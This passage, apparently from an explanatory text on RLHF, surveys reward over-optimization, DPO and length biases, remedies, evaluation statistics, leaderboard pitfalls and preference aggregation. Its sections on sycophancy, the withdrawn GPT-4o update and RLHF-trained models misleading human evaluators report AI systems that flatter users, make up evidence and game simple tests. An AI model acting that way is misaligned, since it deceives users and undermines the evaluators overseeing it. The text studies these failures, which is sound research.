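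The peak gain grew very slowly, roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), 500 times as many comparisons would raise it by only 40%. The fitted curves also include a constant, so the real increase can differ. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation and log M explained 99.0%, too small a difference to show which fits better. √M explained only 80.3%. The general pattern held when the researchers added enough noise to flip a third of the labels.

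Aouad and colleagues also prove, for a simplified model of responses with random quality, that the useful KL divergence grows with log M. Increasing the divergence beyond what the data can support brings no further gain and risks over-optimization. This is a sensible guide for setting a KL budget, but the experiments used no human judgments and imitated reinforcement learning by reweighting existing samples instead of training a policy.

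### Over-optimization in DPO

The same rise and fall occurs with DPO, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) reported this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit comparisons, using DPO, IPO and a related method called SLiC, with seven strengths of KL penalty. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with the posters' own. For all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. With weak penalties, most runs peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data.

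The 1-billion-parameter model got worse almost immediately, and larger models held up better. IPO was the least affected method, and with the largest model it showed little or no over-optimization.

Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, which is surprising because the method that produced them doesn't use reinforcement learning. But a quadratic curve in d, the shape of the best-of-n curve, fitted about equally well, so the results confirm the hump but don't show which formula is right.

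The cause is partly different, because DPO's loss doesn't stop probability from moving to responses outside its pairs, as in the displacement example. In a small simulated task, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to such responses.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes over-optimization in RLHF, DPO and methods that select among finished samples. Changing the algorithm may shift the point at which answer quality peaks, but it doesn't prevent over-optimization.

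### Length and formatting

Length is the best-studied case, because it is easy to measure, easy for a policy to change, and often correlated with quality in the training data. As the tests of reward models showed, Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model undervalued edits that improved a summary by shortening it, choosing the edit 62.6% of the time, against 76.4% for people. An appendix table in the same paper gives slightly different figures, 66.0% and 76.2%, and also covers edits that made the summary longer, which the reward model chose 89.2% of the time and people 88.6%. The reward model therefore recognized useful additions about as well as people did, but was worse than them at recognizing useful cuts.

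A policy tuned against such scores learns to write longer text. When Stiennon and colleagues applied their Reddit-trained models to news articles, the supervised model's summaries averaged 127 characters and the tuned model's averaged 175.

Rafailov and colleagues cite an experiment by Park and colleagues in which DPO kept making responses longer after the win rate had stopped improving. They also measured how much of DPO's implicit reward could be predicted from length alone. Length predicted much more of the reward for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the larger ones, and more when a strong KL penalty kept the policy close to the reference model. They suggest that a model with little capacity, or little room to change, relies on the simplest features that separate preferred responses from rejected ones, such as length.

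The same thing happens with formatting and stock phrases. In an extreme example, Geng and colleagues' model turned nearly every word into a heading after training on pairs that differed by one heading. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Removing a preference for length wouldn't have corrected its preference for apologies.

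### What the remedies can do

**A stronger KL penalty** limits how far the policy can move towards both bad and good responses. In the toy example, β = 2 keeps the repeated word rare but leaves "It's Sydney" more likely than "It's Canberra". Gao and colleagues found that the penalty did no better than stopping earlier. At any given KL divergence, it raised the proxy score but didn't change the gold score. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

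**Early stopping** takes little extra compute and works if the developer knows when to stop. The reward model's score can't show when, because it rises both before and after answer quality peaks. DPO's training statistics don't help either, since Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relation between a DPO model's win rate and either its loss or how often its implicit reward ranked pairs correctly. A developer has to save several versions of the model during training and have independent judges compare their answers.

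Using several reward models helps when they make different mistakes. Suppose five of them score the repeated "Canberra" at 10, 1, 0, −2 and −3, and all five score the plain answer at 2. The repeated word has an average score of 1.2 and a minimum of −3, so ranking by either would put the plain answer first. But if all five learned from the same comparisons, they may all score the repeated word at 10. According to the title of a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues, which Aouad and colleagues cite, such ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

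**Fresh comparisons** address the cause more directly, because judges get to see the responses that the reward model scores too highly. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by assuming that each round of new comparisons restarts the curve. If k rounds each cover an equal part of the distance, the gain becomes

R = d × (α − β × log d + β × log k)

In the earlier example, one round reaches 1.36 at d = 2.72, and two rounds would reach 2.30 at the same distance. The second figure is probably optimistic, because the formula assumes that α and β stay constant and that the distances add up. The formula also can't hold for a very large number of very short rounds, and it leaves the part of the problem caused by noise unchanged. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* proposes replacing some of this labeling with a reward model that keeps adapting to the policy's hidden states during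 training.

**Length control** penalizes longer responses during training. Rafailov and colleagues tried it with DPO on the 2.8-billion-parameter model. It improved the length-corrected win rate, but the model still over-optimized, possibly more than before. With a strong KL penalty, length-controlled DPO did worse than ordinary DPO. The length penalty also discourages useful detail, and the policy can still exploit any other feature that the reward model overvalues.

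Fresh comparisons seem the most valuable of these, because they give the reward model information it lacked. The others mostly limit the damage caused by such gaps. All of them need a measure of quality that doesn't depend on the reward model.

### Checking whether tuning worked

A sound evaluation compares the tuned model with the model that tuning started from, since a comparison with the base model would also include the effect of SFT. It also needs new prompts. Ouyang and colleagues used prompts from customers who had supplied none of the training data.

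1. Choose the prompts and the number of comparisons before looking at any results.
2. Show judges the two responses in random order, without saying which model wrote which. Use people who didn't label the training data, or at least an AI judge that played no part in training.
3. Count a tie as half a win, and report the win rate with a confidence interval.
4. Correct the win rate for length, and report both figures.
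5. Run the same tests of knowledge, skills and safety on both models.
6. Read a random selection of responses, including some that won.

Suppose the tuned model wins 240 of 400 comparisons, each on a different prompt. The win rate w is 0.6, and its standard error is

√(w × (1 − w) / n) = √(0.6 × 0.4 / 400) = 0.0245

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 4.8 percentage points, either way, so it runs from 55.2% to 64.8%. The tuned model is very probably better by these judges' standards. If it had won 52%, the interval would have included 50%. Shrinking the margin to 2 points would take about 2,400 comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues report their main results with such margins, giving InstructGPT a win rate of 85%, plus or minus 3 points, over the original GPT-3.

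The formula assumes independent comparisons, but three judges comparing the same 400 pairs produce 1,200 votes on only 400 prompts. A simple correction is to draw prompts at random with replacement, keeping all the votes on each, recompute the win rate, and repeat this many times to see how much it varies.

To correct for length, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts the winner from the models that wrote the two responses and the logarithm of the ratio of the responses' lengths. Setting that logarithm to zero gives the predicted win rate for responses of equal length. Suppose the tuned model wins 60% of comparisons, its responses are all 30% longer than its rival's, and the regression gives length a coefficient of 0.8. A 60% win rate has log odds of 0.405, and length accounts for 0.8 × log 1.3 = 0.210 of this. The remaining 0.195 corresponds to a win rate of 54.9%.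 That margin of nearly 5 points is weak evidence that the tuned model is better, given some uncertainty about the coefficient.

The corrected figure may not be the fairer one, because the correction removes a real improvement if the longer responses won by including something the user needed. Reading the responses helps to tell why they won.

Choosing the best version of a model is also a form of optimization. If 20 saved versions are all as good as the starting model, and each gets its own 400 comparisons against it, the highest measured win rate will be about 55% on average. A developer who uses win rates to decide when to stop training therefore needs a separate set of prompts to evaluate the chosen version.

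### Abilities lost in tuning

Win rates can miss declines in skills that the evaluation prompts rarely use. Adding the pretraining term reversed much of InstructGPT's decline in reading, common sense and translation but had little effect on labelers' preferences, so those preferences alone would hardly have shown which version had declined more.

Separate tests can also show where a model has improved or stayed the same. In tasks such as summarization, where a response should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic responses than GPT-3 when told to be respectful. It showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias.

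Newer models have losses too, such as Olmo 3's drop of 3.3 points in following precise instructions after DPO.

Both models can answer the same questions, so it is useful to compare them question by question. Suppose that, out of 1,000 questions, the tuned model misses 60 that the original got right and correctly answers 40 that the original missed. The score falls by 2 percentage points. The standard error is about √(60 + 40)/1,000, or 1 point, so the 95% interval for the loss runs from almost zero to about 4 points. A small drop on one test may therefore be due to chance, but similar drops on several related tests probably aren't.

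Standard tests cover only known skills. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends adding safety tests, prompts designed to make the model fail, and checks of calibration to new human judgments. Calibration is worth testing separately because judges who see a single response can't tell how often the model is right when it sounds sure.

### Public leaderboards

Developers often cite public leaderboards as independent evidence. On Chatbot Arena, the best known, users enter their own prompts, read responses from two unnamed models and vote for one. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use fixed prompts and an AI judge instead. These leaderboards include many models and don't rely on a developer's own contractors, but they have several weaknesses:

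- Voters choose their own prompts and needn't check any facts, so a confident, well-formatted answer can beat a more accurate one. Corrections for length and formatting help only with the features they include.
- The users are volunteers, and their questions may differ a great deal from those of a hospital or a software company.
- Developers can train on data from the leaderboard. Chatbot Arena's operators have released about 140,000 human preferences, and Aouad and colleagues took their training prompts from that release.
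- A fixed AI judge has fixed tastes, which developers can learn to satisfy, especially if they use a similar judge in training.
- A developer may test many versions and publish only the best. Singh and colleagues reported in 2025 that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good, the highest rating among them would still be about two standard errors too high on average.

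A developer who tests several variants on a leaderboard and publishes only the best one is doing best-of-n sampling with the leaderboard as the reward model, so the rating can rise for the same reasons that a proxy score does. A leaderboard is useful for deciding which models to try, but a few hundred blind comparisons on prompts from the developer's own users are better evidence of whether tuning worked.

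## When judges prefer the wrong answer

Over-optimization happens when a reward model gives high scores to responses that judges would reject. Tuning can also go wrong even if the reward model predicts judges perfectly, because judges sometimes choose responses that don't serve users.

Suppose a user writes, "Sydney is the capital of Australia, isn't it?" One response agrees, and the other says the capital is Canberra. If 60% of judges choose the response that agrees, a perfect reward model scores it log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 higher. If the reference model writes the two responses equally often and the KL weight β is 0.1, the ideal policy agrees with the user 98% of the time, even though only 60% of judges preferred that response.

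Most remedies for over-optimization don't help here. New comparisons would record the same preference, and every accurate reward model in an ensemble would score the wrong answer higher. If similar judges did the evaluation, the win rate would rise even as the answers got worse. To notice the problem, a developer needs a check that doesn't depend on what judges like, such as a known right answer.

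### Agreeing with the user

The best-studied case is sycophancy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for its source in 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. GPT-4 described how the two responses in each pair differed on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these features correctly predicted the judges' choices in 71.3% of new pairs, about the same accuracy as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

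Matching the user's views was consistently one of the features that best predicted which response judges preferred, though not always the top one. Judges also favored truthful responses. No single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, so the bias towards agreement in any one comparison is modest.

Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one of them. The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored a response that convincingly agreed with the user higher than a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher than the false response. But on the hardest misconceptions, the false response scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers also mostly preferred the explained corrections, but less reliably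 as the misconceptions got harder. The workers had no internet access and were not the users who held the false beliefs.

We can learn little about everyday comparisons from the 95% figure. Sharma and colleagues chose each agreeing response because a reward model scored it highest out of 4,096 samples, and they compared it with a short correction that gave no explanation. The test shows how judges handle an unusually persuasive falsehood, which a capable sycophantic model might write.

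Tuning had mixed effects on sycophancy. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model's feedback on a piece of writing came to depend more on whether the user liked it, and the model repeated users' mistakes more often. But when the team used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 samples, the chosen responses repeated users' mistakes less often and were less swayed by the answers users suggested. The model was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning, so pretraining and SFT must contribute.

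A formal analysis by Shapira and colleagues helps explain the mixed results. According to the summary in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026), tuning increases agreement if the starting model's agreeing samples tend to score higher than its other samples. A bias towards agreement among judges therefore doesn't necessarily make the tuned model more sycophantic, because the starting model's agreeing responses may tend to be worse in other ways.

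Measurements from 2026 also suggest a modest bias. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) graded responses in three preference datasets for how much they validated the user, taking into account whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often came where agreement was appropriate. The paper also cites two 2026 studies by Cheng and colleagues. One found that sycophancy was slightly more common in preferred responses across four datasets, and the other found that users can prefer and trust sycophantic advice about their personal relationships.

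These results count against the simple claim that human judges teach models to flatter. The bias can still do harm, because optimization can turn a small difference in win rates into a large change in behavior. It can also arise without human judges, since Blank and colleagues found that training on pairs no judge had compared could make a model sycophantic.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

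In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time, and began withdrawing it within days. In a post the following week, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI said the update had made the model try too hard to please. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested alone, including fresher data and better use of user feedback and of ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also acknowledged that user ratings can favor agreeable responses.

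ChatGPT users rate replies to their own messages, whereas the crowd workers in Sharma and colleagues' experiment judged replies to someone else's mistaken beliefs. Someone who has just described a quarrel may well give a thumbs-up to a reply that takes their side. Users also rate the reply before they have acted on its advice.

The new model did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model because of the other results, and later called that the wrong decision. The user trial couldn't have exposed the problem, because it measured the same kind of approval that the new reward had encouraged.

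OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a release even when its metrics are good. The company was explaining its own mistake, and it gave no figures for how much each change contributed. Its account supports the view that user ratings played a part, but doesn't show that they were the main cause.

### When wrong answers become more convincing

Judges may also choose a wrong answer because they can't tell that it is wrong. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether tuning makes this more common. They chose two tasks with known right answers, so they could measure correctness and human approval separately.

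In the reading task, a model received a passage of about 5,000 tokens and a question with two possible answers, then chose an answer and argued for it. The researchers tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with PPO, using two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of arguments in this task and the other on general preferences collected on Chatbot Arena. In the programming task, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote solutions to algorithmic problems. Its reward was 1 if a program passed the problem's two simplest tests and 0 otherwise. The researchers chose this reward because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

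The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. Evaluators judged each response without knowing whether the model had produced it before or after tuning. They had 3 minutes for a reading question or 10 minutes for a program, and earned more for correct judgments.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
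| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong responses that evaluators accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance at choosing between the two answers. They tried at least as hard with the tuned model, using the full three minutes on reading questions and spending slightly longer on its programs (558 seconds against 540). Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of the evaluators, depending on the task and reward, so the result can't be explained by a few gullible people.

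Both versions of the reading model made up evidence, but the tuned version's evidence was more convincing and its arguments had fewer internal contradictions. The tuned programming model wrote code that was harder to read but had fewer of the obvious bugs that people look for. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluator had written but only 26.8% of the problem's full set of tests, while the earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set.

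When the team rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. This suggests that the reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

The evaluators had only three minutes, but most people would need well over ten to read a 5,000-token passage, so they had to rely on the model's argument and the quotations in it. In programming, the result follows partly from the design, because the model was rewarded for passing simple tests and the evaluators then relied on simple tests. The reading results with the Chatbot Arena reward are the most worrying, because nobody had designed that reward around the evaluators' habits. The models were small and are now old, and the experiment can't show how often this happens in ordinary chat.

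### Helping judges to choose better

Wen and colleagues' results suggest that giving judges more time isn't enough by itself. The people whose judgments trained the task-specific reward model had no time limit, yet tuning against that model still produced the largest rise in wrong answers accepted by the final evaluators. More time might have helped those evaluators, but the experiment didn't test this.

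Judges could also have better tools. They can use a search engine to check whether Sydney is the capital of Australia, and thorough tests to catch a faulty program that passes simple ones. The people who checked comparisons for Skywork-Reward-V2 had such tools, though the project didn't measure the tools' effect separately.

AI models can also help by breaking a task into smaller parts, writing test cases or criticizing a response. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Wen and colleagues point out that most studies of such methods had not tested them on subtle, misleading errors, and name a 2022 study of AI critiques by Saunders and colleagues as an exception. An AI critic may also share the policy's mistakes, as other AI judges do.

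Sharma and colleagues added an exchange to the start of the reward model's input in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees. With this addition, the responses that the Claude 2 reward model chose from a set of samples were consistently less sycophantic, but the problem remained. Without this exchange, the reward model chose a sycophantic response to the hardest misconceptions about 75% of the time from 4,096 samples. An ideal judge that always preferred the truth would still have chosen one about 25% of the time, because for some misconceptions none of the samples was truthful.

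Another idea is to ask for the judgment later. If a chatbot tells a shopper that a camera has a feature it lacks, the shopper may be happy with the answer until the camera arrives. In *RLHS* (2025), an AI model simulates what happens after the user acts on a response, and the judge sees that outcome before giving feedback. The paper reports that models trained this way served users' interests better than models trained on immediate feedback. However, AI models stood in for human judges in both kinds of training, and the method depends on how accurately the simulating model predicts outcomes.

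Developers can also look for unwanted preferences in the reward. In *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026) compare versions of a policy saved during tuning and have a language model describe what is changing. Their program keeps the descriptions that best account for the reward. With one public reward model, they found that tuning made the policy more willing to discuss illegal acts. Developers can use this method to learn that something is wrong with the comparisons, but correcting them still requires better judgments.

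### Do recorded choices express preferences?

All these replies assume that judges have a preference and that better conditions would reveal it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question this in a position paper, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They cite survey research since the 1960s that found people often answer questions they have no opinion on. Other research shows that people build preferences on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. For example, people choose differently when told a treatment has 90% survival than when told it has 10% mortality.

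They looked for these effects in two datasets. One was PRISM, in which people rate chatbot responses. It contains 683 pairs of ratings that the same person gave to nearly identical material. In 20% of these pairs, the ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

In PluriHarms, people rate how harmful a prompt is. When the same person rated two differently worded prompts with the same meaning, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One judge gave ratings of 100 and 0 to two requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor.

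Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 inconsistencies in one PRISM sample, all from repeated ratings that differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 of them (57%) as "non-attitudes", meaning that the person had no real preference. Because the 44 cases include only inconsistent ratings, this doesn't mean that most recorded preferences are non-attitudes.

The less consistent PluriHarms judges were also more lenient. The more consistent half rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, and removing the most inconsistent judges reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. If inconsistent judges do err toward leniency, averaging ratings won't fully cancel their errors. But part of this pattern could come from the scale. Someone who gives nearly every prompt a score close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so strict judges may look more reliable than they are.

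All these data are ratings, which people find harder to give consistently than comparisons. A judge who rates a greeting 10 one day and 100 the next might still choose the better of two greetings every time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that judges probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, but leave open whether filtering out inconsistent judges would improve a reward model. A developer could test how consistently judges compare responses by showing them a few of the same pairs twice, some weeks apart and in the opposite order.

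Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that a judge's state of mind while working is another source of instability. A judge who has spent hours on distressing material might start to favor warm, reassuring replies over measured ones. Suppose rested judges choose the measured reply 60% of the time and strained judges choose it 40% of the time. If strained judges make 70% of the comparisons, the measured reply wins only 46% of them overall, and tuning moves the policy away from it. Checking whether judges agree with each other wouldn't reveal this, because people working under the same conditions would shift in the same direction.

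They have no data showing that judges' state has this effect, and present it as a hypothesis with five predictions and a plan for testing them. They note that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation rather than from comparing responses. Instability in people's ratings is well documented, but its effect on comparisons is largely untested.

### When users want different things

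Even careful judges with settled preferences can mislead a reward model if they disagree. Suppose 60% of users slightly prefer a short answer, while the other 40% can't use the short answer and need a detailed one. The table shows how much each answer benefits each group, from 0 to 1.

| | Short answer | Detailed answer |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of users | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 40% of users | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Average benefit | 0.40 | 0.66 |

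If everyone always chooses the answer that benefits them more, the short answer wins 60% of comparisons. The reward model scores it higher, and with a weak KL penalty the policy nearly always gives it. The average benefit is then 0.40 instead of a possible 0.66. The comparisons record that a majority prefers the short answer, but not that the minority loses much more from it than the majority gains.

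Using the average as the goal is a choice, which *The Sign Estimator* (2025) supports by citing a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. The theorem shows that a few assumptions about rational and impartial choice imply that we should add up everyone's utility. Critics can reply that we can't easily compare one person's benefit with another's, or that a small gain for many shouldn't outweigh a serious harm to a few. But a method that doesn't even give users a good average result would be hard to defend on most views.

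In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study how large this loss can get. They divide the best achievable average benefit by the tuned policy's average benefit, and define distortion as the largest value this ratio can take over all possible groups of users. In the example, the ratio is 0.66/0.40 = 1.65.

They assume that people choose with some randomness. A user picks response x over response y with probability

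σ(s × (benefit of x − benefit of y))

A large s means people nearly always pick what benefits them more. Gölz and colleagues write β for this number, but it is unrelated to the KL weight. Randomness helps because people with weak preferences choose less consistently than people with strong ones, so the overall win rate contains some information about how much people care.

| s | Win rate of the short answer | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for RLHF without a KL penalty |
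|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 38% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 44% | 5.0 | 25 |
| 20 | 53% | 10 | 100 |

At the three lower values of s, the detailed answer wins, so RLHF gives the correct result. At s = 20, the majority prefers the short answer only slightly, but now chooses it consistently enough for it to win.

The third column comes from the formula (s/2) × (1 + e⁻ˢ)/(1 − e⁻ˢ), which applies when there are many possible responses and each user makes one comparison. The proof uses cases where no amount of such data can identify the best response. Take s = 10, and suppose 4.8% of users get a benefit of 1 from one special response and nothing from any other. Everyone else gets nothing from the special response and 0.01 from each of the others. Judges then split evenly on every pair of responses, so the comparisons can't be used to tell which response is special, even though its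 average benefit is 0.048, five times that of any other.

RLHF can do much worse than this minimum when a KL limit keeps the policy close to the reference model. The following figures illustrate Gölz and colleagues' construction, again with s = 10.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.97% of users | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.03% of users | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average benefit | 0.1 | 0.0003 | 0.9997 |

Suppose judges compare three responses, A, B and C. A beats B in 73% of direct comparisons. Both nearly always lose to C, but B beats C slightly more often than A does (3.5 times in 10,000 rather than 2.7) because the few judges who favor B prefer it very strongly. If C appears in the comparison data 22,000 times as often as A or B, the reward model learns about A and B almost entirely from their comparisons with C, so it scores B higher. If the reference model also rarely produces C, the KL limit effectively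 restricts the policy to A and B, and training favors B. The average benefit is then less than 1/300 of what A would give. In examples like this, distortion grows exponentially with s.

DPO has the same weakness in their analysis. Nash learning from human feedback avoids it. This method looks for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy within the same KL limit, rather than reducing preferences to a single score. In the example, it would choose A, which beats B directly. Its distortion never exceeds the values in the third column of the earlier table, no matter how developers choose the pairs.

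The result also applies to leaderboards. Chatbot Arena gives each model one score, but its voters have very different needs, so the top model could serve the average user worse than a lower-ranked one. Gölz and colleagues also worry that the site shows new and highly ranked models more often, because the worst outcomes in their analysis come from uneven sampling.

Oko, Ulichney and colleagues defended RLHF in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026). They trace the exponential loss to the mismatch between the responses that judges compare and those that the reference model writes, which was extreme in the example. They analyze a version of RLHF that clips rewards, limiting how high or low they can be. In a typical case, its distortion grows in proportion to s × B, apart from logarithmic factors, where B limits the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability in the comparison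 data and its probability in the reference model. A response that is 1,000 times as common in one as in the other has a log ratio of only 6.9, so even a large mismatch causes moderate distortion.

When the two distributions match, distortion grows only in proportion to s, which is the best any method can do up to a constant factor. Gölz and colleagues had left this case open. The result is another reason to collect comparisons of the reference model's own samples. The defense is weaker for recipes that use fixed pairs from other models, and DPO has no separate reward to clip.

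Both papers prove worst-case results, but neither measures how much benefit users of a real chatbot lose. They also treat each prompt separately and assume that nothing identifies which group a user belongs to. In the example with short and detailed answers, a model that could tell the groups apart, perhaps by asking one question first, could give each group the answer it prefers. The average benefit would then be 0.72, higher than if everyone got the same answer.
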